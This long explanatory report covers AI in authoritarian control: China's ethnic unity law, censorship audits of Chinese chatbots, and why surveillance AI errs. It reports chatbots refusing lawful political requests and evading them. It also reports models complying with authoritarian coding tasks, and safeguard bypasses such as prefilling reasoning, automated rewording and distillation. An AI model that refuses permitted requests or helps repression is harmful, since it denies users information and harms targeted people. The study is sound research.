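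This is probably right where a government wants to follow a few hundred known activists in its capital. Watching a whole population is harder. The buyer gets cameras and software, but it still needs accurate identity records and officers who can interpret the results and visit the people identified. In China itself, cameras had no measurable effect on unrest without AI, and police departments changed whom they hired when they bought the AI. Carrozza and colleagues offer no measurements from the buying countries, so their argument remains a reasonable prediction.

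### Enforcing the ethnic unity law

The Chinese government can now use its surveillance system to enforce a new law on "ethnic unity". Civicus Monitor's *Activists and critics continue to be criminalised* reports that the law took effect on 1 July 2026 despite warnings from the United Nations. It requires schools to use Mandarin as the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. On paper, anyone in the world who undermines that unity can be liable.

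*AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that the law is too broad for officials to enforce without AI. Article 31 includes a duty to delete and report banned content, which platforms already do largely with software. Article 52 tells local governments to improve their early warning of ethnic "risks and hazards", which could easily mean more scoring of the kind used in Xinjiang. Police in Tibet have also deployed drones, especially in areas prone to protest, according to research on police purchases cited in Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026).

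Automated monitoring has worked less well in minority languages than in Mandarin because developers have far less text and speech to train it on. Article 15 of the law promotes the digitalisation of minority languages, which may help to preserve them but also produces training data for AI. State-funded institutions, including a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, are already building large language models for such monitoring. These are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview published by Global Issues, describes platforms that scan text, audio and video in Tibetan and Uyghur for dissent, religious activity and efforts to promote minority culture. KION, an American broadcaster, reports that Chinese companies are developing models for Mongolian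 and Korean as well, with government funding.

The same models can both analyse and generate text. Lopez and Ottinger expect the state to use AI to produce the messages about national unity that the law promotes, and to compile intelligence on people the state wants to monitor.

The law had been in force for less than five months when Lopez and Ottinger published their essay, so nobody yet knows how well any of this works. The ban on what parents teach at home will be especially hard to enforce with software, since officials will usually learn of a breach only if a child, teacher or neighbour tells them. Lopez and Ottinger also found that the Chinese models they tested would still write hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. This suggests that the companies' own controls are weaker outside Mandarin, but it doesn't show how well police software detects dissent in those languages,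 because refusing a request and searching other people's messages are different tasks.

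## Political censorship in AI chatbots

Chinese companies have to censor their chatbots as well as their users' posts, even though a chatbot generates each answer only after someone asks a question. Audits show that these companies block many political answers, but the number varies with the model, the language and whether people use the company's own service.

### Where politics enters a model

A company first trains a large language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and the model picks up facts and opinions from them. If most Chinese documents about an event repeat the official account, the model will tend to repeat it too. The company can also remove documents before training. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes this as the deepest way to change a model, because a model cannot easily produce information it has never seen. It is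 also the most expensive way, because the company has to train the model again if it changes the documents.

The company then trains the model to give the kinds of answers it wants. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the company adjusts the first model towards answers that score well. A company can reward a chatbot for refusing to explain how to build a bomb, or for refusing to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. This training changes the model itself, so copies keep the effect, although further training can remove it.

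Lastly, the company can control the model while people are using it, by adding hidden instructions to every conversation and using separate software to check questions and replies for banned content. Such filters are cheap and quick to change, but they work only on a service the company runs.

### What China requires of providers

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the party's official list of virtues. They ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. They also ban discrimination, obscenity and false information, which many other governments restrict too.

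Under the measures, providers must use lawful training data and are responsible as producers for what their chatbots write. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop or remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service illegally, the provider must act against that user, keep the records and report the activity.

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and must file their algorithms with the state. An earlier draft of the rules required all providers that serve the public to undergo the assessment (Library of Congress, 2023). *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed the filing in 2024.

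The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities can develop models for their own use without meeting these requirements, and the measures do not obviously apply to a company that only publishes a model for others to download. Regulators can have a foreign chatbot blocked if it does not comply.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) gives these broad duties numbers. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped to draft this national standard, which took effect in November 2025. It tells providers to:

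- reject a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy"
- combine any foreign training data with domestic data in a reasonable proportion
- keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week
- test the model with at least 2,000 questions, and make sure that at least 90 per cent of its unfiltered output is acceptable
- keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer

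A company therefore cannot make its chatbot refuse every question about politics. The chatbot should answer some questions about China's political system, history and heroes, and the rest of the standard limits what those answers can contain.

In practice the regulator may ask for more. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model should refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party.

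### What the audits found

In 2023 and 2025, Jennifer Pan, who had worked on the studies of social media censorship, and Xu Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek), and the other five were versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Pan and Xu asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and (except with Ernie Bot) in English.

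They counted a reply as a refusal if it was empty, or if it was short and contained a typical refusal phrase. To detect omissions, they measured the length of answers and checked whether each gave the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, whom a court imprisoned for leaking Document No. 9, had to say that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. They called an answer completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts, whether it left them out or replaced them with something false.

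In Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the foreign models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. The difference in accuracy between Chinese and foreign models was less clear. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 per cent, were within the foreign models' range of 6 to 10 per cent. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* describes an American government evaluation which found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate party narratives four times as often as American ones.

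One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned co-author of Charter 08, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. The model could have given this answer without anyone planning it, because language models often invent facts about people who rarely appear in their training data, and censorship of the Chinese internet leaves less text to train them on.

The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weak technology or general caution cannot fully explain the larger gap on sensitive ones. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. But it also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu do not treat its lower refusal rate as proof that the measures caused the later models' refusals.

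*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots follow the pattern that King and colleagues found on social media, where censors worked hardest against posts that might bring people together. The researchers compared four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) with four American models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and also tested two smaller ones. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some asked for help expressing an opinion and others for help organising people, either for or against the government. Each request had three versions, differing only in the names of the cities and the government. Two AI systems classified the replies, and human coders checked a sample of 480.

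| Share of English requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the names to Chinese cities, it refused and recommended official channels.

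The Chinese models refused 60 per cent of requests for help with organising, compared with 33 per cent of requests to express an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 54 per cent of requests for help with organising and 24 per cent of requests to express an opinion. King and colleagues had found the same pattern in the censorship of social media posts.

But the chatbots also refused 42 per cent of the requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Social media censors had left much of this criticism online, where officials could learn from it. When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify the requests, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled 95 per cent of the critical ones as not mobilising anyone. The chatbots may refuse too much because their companies could be penalised for a forbidden answer, though the study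 cannot rule out other causes, such as safety training that made the models wary of political requests in general.

The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, so Chinese regulation cannot explain the whole pattern. The study's overall comparison between the two countries' models is weak. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but this difference could easily be chance and disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models. The comparison between versions of the same request is much stronger evidence, because nothing else about the request changed.

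Language also affects the results. The models evaded the request in 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English, for instance by sending the user to official channels without openly refusing. An audit that counts only open refusals would miss these evasions. NIST, the American government's standards institute, found that another Kimi model was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), which used 50 questions in English, Chinese and Finnish, also reports more bias towards the state in Chinese. Pan and Xu found that language had a smaller effect, well below the difference between Chinese and foreign models.

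### The company's service and the downloaded model

Pan and Xu sent their questions directly to the models through a programming interface, but most people use a website or an app, where the company can add filters. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the filters on five Chinese chatbot websites in March 2025 (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They typed in 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese (240 in all), and repeated each test five times. They also recorded the data sent between each company's server and their browser.

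Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These figures exclude refusals by the models themselves, so Doubao may not have answered the rest freely.

Some filters rejected a question before the model could begin. Four of the five services did this when asked in Chinese what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, or about "May 35th", a way of writing 4 June that people invented to avoid censorship. Other filters acted after a web search or while the model was replying. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the website replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. The filters on questions were very consistent, but those on replies were much less so because a model words its answers differently each time.

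Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its trained parameters. Running the model privately avoids the filters on the company's website, but not any censorship trained into the model itself. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, still censored its answers when run privately. The researchers asked it 30 questions on each of 96 topics drawn largely from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. R1 censored every answer on 66 of the topics, usually by giving a stock statement praising China's position instead of refusing.

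DeepSeek's other models censored far less than R1. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 censored but that American models did not treat as harmful. V3, the general-purpose model DeepSeek had released a month before R1, censored 13 per cent of these questions. DeepSeek had also made six smaller models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on R1's answers, a method called distillation. None of these models censored more than 0.3 per cent.

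Distillation can easily pass on censorship. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, the resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. The examples DeepSeek used to train its smaller models therefore probably contained few political questions. This would explain why Fortune (2025) could get a small version on a laptop to answer a question about Xi Jinping that the online R1 would not. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) similarly reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it said the evidence showed they existed.

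Skilled users can also remove censorship from R1 itself. Naseh and colleagues got it to answer 98 per cent of the censored questions by starting its reasoning with a few ordinary words. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics, and its version no longer refused or gave stock answers to any of the questions. The retrained model still made mistakes, such as calling the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader in the 1989 protests.

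For people in China, a downloaded model is therefore a little like a VPN, because those who make the effort can use it to get around the controls. But the full R1 is too large for an ordinary laptop, and most of the Beijing students with a free VPN did not look for political news. People with a convenient app on their phones have even less reason to set up their own model.

### State media in models made abroad

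Chinese propaganda also affects models that China does not regulate, because companies everywhere train on text from the internet. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with about 730,000 Chinese articles that newspapers had printed from government scripts or that had appeared on Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi's ideas. They searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24 per cent among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so other websites had copied much of the text.

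Companies do not publish the training data for their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included the text.

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2, an American open-weight model, extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the government, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news about similar subjects had a weaker effect, as did a random sample of Chinese web pages. In one example, the original model called China an autocracy, while the model with the most training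 on scripted news called it a democracy.

Waight and colleagues also asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each prompt was in, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50 per cent, as expected by chance. An AI judge found the same pattern with real users' questions about Xi and the party. The researchers also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

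Each of these results could have another cause, since people who write in Chinese may think better of China for reasons unrelated to propaganda. The Llama 2 experiment is the best evidence against this explanation, because the scripted articles had a larger effect than other Chinese text, but it used a small model that had seen little Chinese before. Together, the tests are strong evidence that state media influences foreign models, though they can't show by how much. Messing, one of the co-authors, repeated several of the tests on newer models and found that every model still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English.

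### Whether Chinese models carry liberal ideas into China

The economist Tyler Cowen is associated with the opposite argument, that Chinese models carry liberal ideas into China because companies train them on text from all over the world. A chatbot that refuses to discuss Tiananmen might still answer questions about a contract or a family quarrel in ways that reflect the ideas that individuals have rights and that people should settle disagreements by argument. Clinton made a similar argument about the internet, that the party would get unwelcome ideas along with a technology it needed.

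For this to work, Chinese models would have to give answers in Chinese that are more liberal than the media people already use, and those answers would have to change users' opinions. Researchers could test the second condition much as Chen and Yang tested foreign news, by giving a chatbot to a random group of people and later comparing their opinions with those of a control group.

There is some evidence for the first step. V3 answered most of the questions that R1 censored, and R1 could answer nearly all of them after a little prompting, so both models had learned much that the party would rather hide. But a model can know about censored events without having a liberal outlook. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and judged how favourable the descriptions were. Models from China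 and the West differed in ideology, as did Chinese models for domestic users and those with a more international focus. Of the nine current models Messing compared, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

Training on text from around the world has therefore not given Chinese models a Western outlook, although they could still be more liberal than Chinese newspapers. None of these studies followed users over time, so they provide no evidence for the second step. The party can also weaken the first step, since companies are already supposed to screen their sources and balance foreign text with domestic text under the 2025 standard.

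### Safety methods in the hands of censors

The training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing Tiananmen. Ball and Hackemann argue that researchers who work on alignment, which means making AI systems follow human intentions and values, are unintentionally building tools for censors, because the methods work for whoever chooses the values. Research that makes it harder to trick models into giving dangerous answers also helps governments prevent users from tricking them into giving forbidden political ones. Ball and Hackemann want this research to continue because they think it prevents serious harm, but they call for competition between different models, better audits and more public education, and want researchers to consider how others could misuse their work.

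The best reply is that censors depend little on this research. Chinese companies used keyword lists and human censors before chatbots existed, and Ablove and colleagues found that they still rely on old-fashioned blocking because alignment is too unreliable to meet strict legal requirements. The basic alignment methods also make chatbots follow instructions, so any company that can build a useful chatbot already has them. Holding back safety research would make chatbots more dangerous everywhere, and the Chinese government could still order companies to filter them.

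This reply is convincing for services that a company runs itself, but less so for open-weight models, where filters do not work and the censorship has to be built into the model. Current methods of building it in are weak. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues used software to reword requests that Chinese models had refused in English, and the models then answered about three-quarters of them. Claude and Gemini, two of the American models, were much harder to get around. If Chinese companies learned to make their models as resistant, censorship would be more likely to survive when people download a model and run it themselves.

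## Why AI control makes errors and depends on people

Chatbot filters and police risk scores both use software to separate dangerous behaviour from harmless behaviour, and it is sometimes wrong. A filter's mistake leaves someone without an answer, while a wrong risk score may lead police to detain someone who never thought of protesting, or to overlook someone who is planning to. Feldstein and Joshi say AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency. Other political scientists mostly accept this, but argue that rulers will still misjudge whom to fear, learn too little from frightened citizens, and depend on staff they cannot fully trust.

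### False alarms and missed threats

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that predicts trouble scores each person or message, and somebody has to choose the score at which the authorities step in. Lowering this threshold makes the system flag more harmless people as threats (false positives), while raising it makes the system miss more real threats (false negatives).

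Real opponents are rare, so even a system with a low false positive rate can flag far more innocent people than opponents. Suppose that 100 people in a city of 1,000,000 are organising protests. At a low threshold, the system flags 90 per cent of the organisers and 1 per cent of everyone else, which gives the police a list of 90 organisers and 9,999 innocent people. At a stricter threshold, it flags 60 per cent of the organisers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The list then has only about 1,000 innocent people, but the police miss 40 of the organisers.

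The general formula is:

share of flagged people who are organisers = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the organisers' share of the population, c is the share of organisers the system catches, and f is the share of other people it wrongly flags. In the example p is 0.0001, so the answer is 0.9 per cent at the low threshold and 5.7 per cent at the strict one. A single accuracy figure hides this, because a system that flagged nobody would classify 99.99 per cent of the city's people correctly.

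Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI cannot solve the problem, because more computing power does not make dissidents less rare. They are right about p, but a better model can reduce f. If it still caught 90 organisers but wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of everyone else, it would flag about 100 innocent people, and nearly half of the people the police visited would be organisers. The police would still have to choose a threshold, but the trade-off would be much less severe.

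They can also check the first list against other evidence. Suppose a second test keeps 90 per cent of the organisers on the low-threshold list and 1 per cent of the innocent people. That leaves 81 organisers and about 100 others. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. A nurse may look odd in both her phone records and the camera footage because she works nights.

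Anastasopoulos and Lian make a better argument, that once people learn what attracts attention, they use coded language, leave their phones at home or move to private chats, and the model's old patterns stop working. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But avoiding detection makes organising harder, because an organiser without a phone reaches fewer people. Police can also treat avoidance itself as suspicious, as the authorities in Xinjiang did with people who avoided using their own front doors. This leads to false positives again, since most people who keep to themselves are not planning anything.

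AI is much more reliable when the police already know whom they want, as Anastasopoulos and Lian accept. In 2019 Moscow's metro surveillance system helped identify Nikolay Glukhin, who had demonstrated alone. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his right to privacy. The reduction in unrest that Beraja and colleagues measured in China came from facial recognition, so prediction may have contributed little to it.

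### The algorithm registry and the health codes

Anastasopoulos and Lian take their main cases from China. Since March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required large platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies must assess their own systems and update their entries when the systems change, and a major change can lead to a security review. In August 2022 the regulator published the first entries, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

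Anastasopoulos and Lian read a lot into this registry when they see in it a continual struggle over how much error the government can tolerate. The registry covers systems that choose what people see, not the ones police use to choose suspects. They also cite no entry in which officials set or changed an error threshold. Beijing clearly wants to supervise companies' algorithms, but it would want that even if the algorithms never made mistakes.

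The health codes used during the pandemic provide better evidence. Phone apps gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public building or leave home. Errors in phone location data forced some people to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings and planned to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them.

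That October, banners on Sitong Bridge in Beijing condemned the controls and called for the removal of the "dictator". In late November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped them. Crowds protested in several cities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without words the police could object to, and the demonstrations became known as the White Paper protests.

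On 7 December the government dropped many of its restrictions, and officials began telling people that the virus had weakened. The police detained or pressured some of the protesters, and censors suppressed discussion of what had happened. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

The protests were mainly about the lockdowns, although false positives from the health codes added to the anger. Even a code that never made a mistake would have kept huge numbers of people at home, because that was the policy. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves mention economic and administrative strain among the reasons for the reversal. In Henan, officials changed the codes on purpose, so that was not a prediction error. The episode is better evidence of a different danger for rulers, that an automated system restricting almost everyone will give them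 all the same complaint.

### Whether a ruler minds false alarms

A false alarm uses police time and loses the government goodwill, and how much depends on what the government does to the people it flags. If checking someone takes an officer half a day, the 10,089 people on the low-threshold list would keep about 20 officers busy for a working year, which a city of a million could easily spare. If the system produced a new list that long every week, the city would need about 1,000 officers for the checks alone. Governments can avoid much of this work by having software do the first check or by secretly watching the people on the list.

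Some governments are willing to punish many innocent people to avoid missing a few dangerous ones. In Xinjiang, officials sent nearly two-thirds of the people on one week's list to internment camps, though they could hardly have believed that all of them were dangerous. The party could do this to Uyghurs without much risk of unrest elsewhere, because most people in China are Han Chinese and did not expect to be next. But it gave way over the health codes, which also applied to the Han majority, including people in Beijing and Shanghai. The calibration dilemma therefore limits control over a whole population much more than it limits the persecution of a minority.

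Inaccurate surveillance can also deter people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. People who overestimate the system censor themselves, so the government gets obedience without having to enforce it. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes. But mistakes can also frighten people, since someone who knows that police detain the innocent may become more careful, although people have less reason to obey if obeying does not protect them.

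### What frightened people leave out of the data

Even when fear works, it deprives the government of information. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI might turn the dictator's habit of collecting all information in one place from a handicap into an advantage. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in Foreign Affairs in 2022 that officials under authoritarian rule falsify any figure that affects their careers, and that AI would learn from the falsified figures. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, admits that this was a plausible argument without much evidence. He then describes an experiment by Eddie Yang, at that time a doctoral student in San Diego, that tested something very similar. (David Yang, who co-wrote "AI-tocracy", is a different researcher.)

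Engineers usually train censorship software on many posts labelled as sensitive or harmless, and it learns which features go with each label. If people have stopped writing a certain kind of criticism, the software has few examples of it and may not recognise it later. Eddie Yang studied this with 10 million Weibo posts, which he scored for political sensitivity using a model from a Chinese social media company.

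According to the abstract of Eddie Yang's paper, given in the 2023 blog post *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, the AI censored less accurately the more censorship and repression there had been beforehand. Its accuracy fell further in times of crisis. Yang's explanation is that in a crisis people say what they really think, including opinions that were missing from the software's training data. Before the White Paper protests of November 2022, for example, nobody had a reason to mark a picture of blank paper as sensitive.

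Adding more Weibo posts hardly improved the software, because the new posts left out the same things as the old ones. Adding Chinese-language posts on similar subjects from Twitter made it significantly more accurate. Twitter users outside China could write freely, so their posts gave the software examples of dissent. These posts are an imperfect substitute, since Chinese people abroad do not talk exactly as people in China would without censorship.

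Farrell correctly concludes that authoritarian governments have a hidden dependence on freer countries for accurate information, but this does them little harm as long as they can collect what people in those countries publish. Eddie Yang himself wrote in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that autocracies have the advantage in this exchange, because they take valuable data from democracies while democracies get data distorted by repression. Waight and colleagues later found this with Chinese state media in American chatbots.

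Large language models have probably fixed more of the problem since then. Companies train them on text from all over the world, so a censor can describe in ordinary words what the model should look for instead of assembling examples of dissent. When Liu and colleagues asked Chinese chatbots to classify political requests, most of the chatbots recognised criticism that did not try to mobilise anyone. Nobody seems to have repeated Eddie Yang's experiment with such models, so his results are a better guide to older censorship software than to large language models.

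Recognising dissent in a post is also easier than finding out what silent people think. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a study of Chinese social media users, found that self-censorship was common because people wanted to keep their posts and accounts and avoid a police summons. They thought the best ways to get around the censors were satire, acronyms and words that sound like banned ones. A better model may understand the satire, but it cannot analyse opinions that people never post. The study also found that people who thought self-censorship necessary were more likely to support censorship, so a government would be wrong to assume that everyone who keeps quiet secretly opposes it.

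Governments can learn from what people do as well as from what they write. Shopping, travel and bank withdrawals are harder to fake than opinions, though they reveal less about politics. China's government also learned from the complaints it tolerated on Weibo until 2013.

Repression can hide discontent from a ruler, a danger Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) re-examine it with a formal model in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* and point out that heavy repression also leaves the opposition unsure how popular the ruler is. Unhappy citizens may then never risk acting, so a ruler can be badly informed and still safe, at least until an event like the Urumqi fire shows people how many others are angry.

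One reader of Farrell's article objected that the party had governed since 1949 with informants and local officials' reports, and had not needed especially good data. Poor information had terrible results, above all in the famine after the Great Leap Forward, but the party survived them. So a lack of honest data may do more to make a government rule badly than to make it fall.

### Loyal officials and capable ones

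Local officials may hide bad news when Beijing demands stability and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems have an interest in overstating how well their systems work. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that a figure from a computer can look more objective than an official's report, even when the figure is based on data the official supplied.

A ruler could appoint better officials, but capable ones can be dangerous. A general who wins wars has the skill and the following to stage a coup, while a mediocre one owes his position entirely to the ruler. Many dictators have therefore chosen loyal people over competent ones, which political scientists call the loyalty-competence trade-off. A ruler who chooses loyalty gets a government that makes worse decisions and copes badly in emergencies. Repression can worsen the trade-off, because a ruler who has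 made many enemies has more to fear from losing power and so values loyalty even more.

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in Foreign Affairs in October 2026 that AI appears to let a ruler watch officials more closely, which would make it safer to appoint capable ones, or replace some of them with machines. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises the argument.

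China has tried the first approach with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or favouring relatives. Local governments began to switch it off in 2019, under pressure from the officials it was watching. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well for them to tolerate. That is plausible, but he does not report how many of the 8,700 were guilty. The calibration dilemma applies to officials as much as to protesters, and officials would also resent a system that often accused honest people.

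In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) expects monitoring of this kind to succeed more often. Civil servants can sometimes resist abuses of power by working slowly, leaking documents or refusing to cooperate, because politicians cannot see everything their officials do or believe. Governments now collect more data about their staff, and AI can combine and analyse it. Nagawa argues that illiberal leaders can already use this to find and punish officials they consider disloyal, and that democracies should update the laws that protect civil servants.

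Zero Trust is some evidence against her view, because the officials under surveillance defeated it. But they were resisting a check on corruption, which many of them had reason to oppose. They might not defend a few colleagues whom the leadership accused of disloyalty. Software may also be worse at detecting disloyalty than corruption. A corrupt official usually leaves records of property or payments, while a disloyal one may do nothing unusual until a crisis. Officials also have even more reason than other citizens to hide their opinions.

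### Replacing officials and depending on engineers

Some governments also want to replace people with AI. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its newsreaders do not exist, and that "These anchors don't need a salary or insurance." AI newsreaders also will not protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022 when she ran onto a live Russian news programme with an anti-war sign. Two proposals to hand government work to AI are still plans. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

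A machine is also less likely than a person to refuse an order on grounds of conscience, though it may. *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026) tested five leading AI models in March 2026 and found that three resisted many direct requests to help with authoritarian projects. All five mostly complied when the request looked like routine programming, even though the surrounding code made the purpose plain. An official who sees only a small part of a project may cooperate for a similar reason.

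Gunitsky and Schneier's main objection to automation is that somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the systems. A ruler usually cannot judge this work, so he depends on a small group of engineers. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Rome's emperors and sometimes chose the next one. Engineers could decide which threats the ruler hears about and who appears on an arrest list. In June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his men towards Moscow, and Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky suggests that in a future revolt, engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay the warnings by a few hours.

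When many programmers left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the government gave tech workers deferments from military service, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their companies from taxes. It later excused IT workers from that autumn's mobilisation. Gunitsky takes this generosity as a sign of programmers' power. But Russia's banks, factories and army also need programmers, so the government had good economic reasons to keep them.

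He describes no case in which engineers deliberately misled a ruler. Rulers could also reduce the danger by having separate teams of engineers check one another's systems, just as many dictators have kept several secret police forces to watch one another. Unlike the Roman guards, engineers have no weapons, so they would need soldiers or politicians on their side to remove anyone. They might still make a coup easier for someone else.

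Most authoritarian governments cannot build the best AI and will have to rent it from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the Emirates' large new data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 an American export order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler who used such a model to run his ministries could lose it overnight. Open-weight models reduce that risk, but he would still need computers and people who can run them. Foreign staff can be an advantage because they have little interest in local politics. Byzantine emperors employed foreign guards for that reason.

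### Who carries out the orders

Someone also has to act on what the system reports. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who carry out the coercion can shirk, defect or disobey. In Bangladesh in 2024, the government knew where the protesters were, but the army was unwilling to enforce the curfew against them. Iran had installed AI cameras to catch women who did not cover their hair, but many women continued to defy the rule. When millions of Iranians protested in January 2026, the government survived by having its forces and foreign militias fire on them. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

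AI can reduce this problem by making enforcement easier. Soldiers may refuse to shoot into a crowd, but few police officers will refuse to visit one person at home and warn her not to go out on Saturday. If the police can identify the right people early, they need fewer officers and can ask less of each one. In China, police departments hired fewer officers after they bought AI. The monitoring that Nagawa describes could also make it harder for officers to agree among themselves to disobey.

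A single refusal may not be enough to stop a crackdown. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the demonstrators. The party court-martialled him and sent the troops in under other commanders. Disobedience endangers a ruler mainly when it spreads, and AI is most useful to him before it does.

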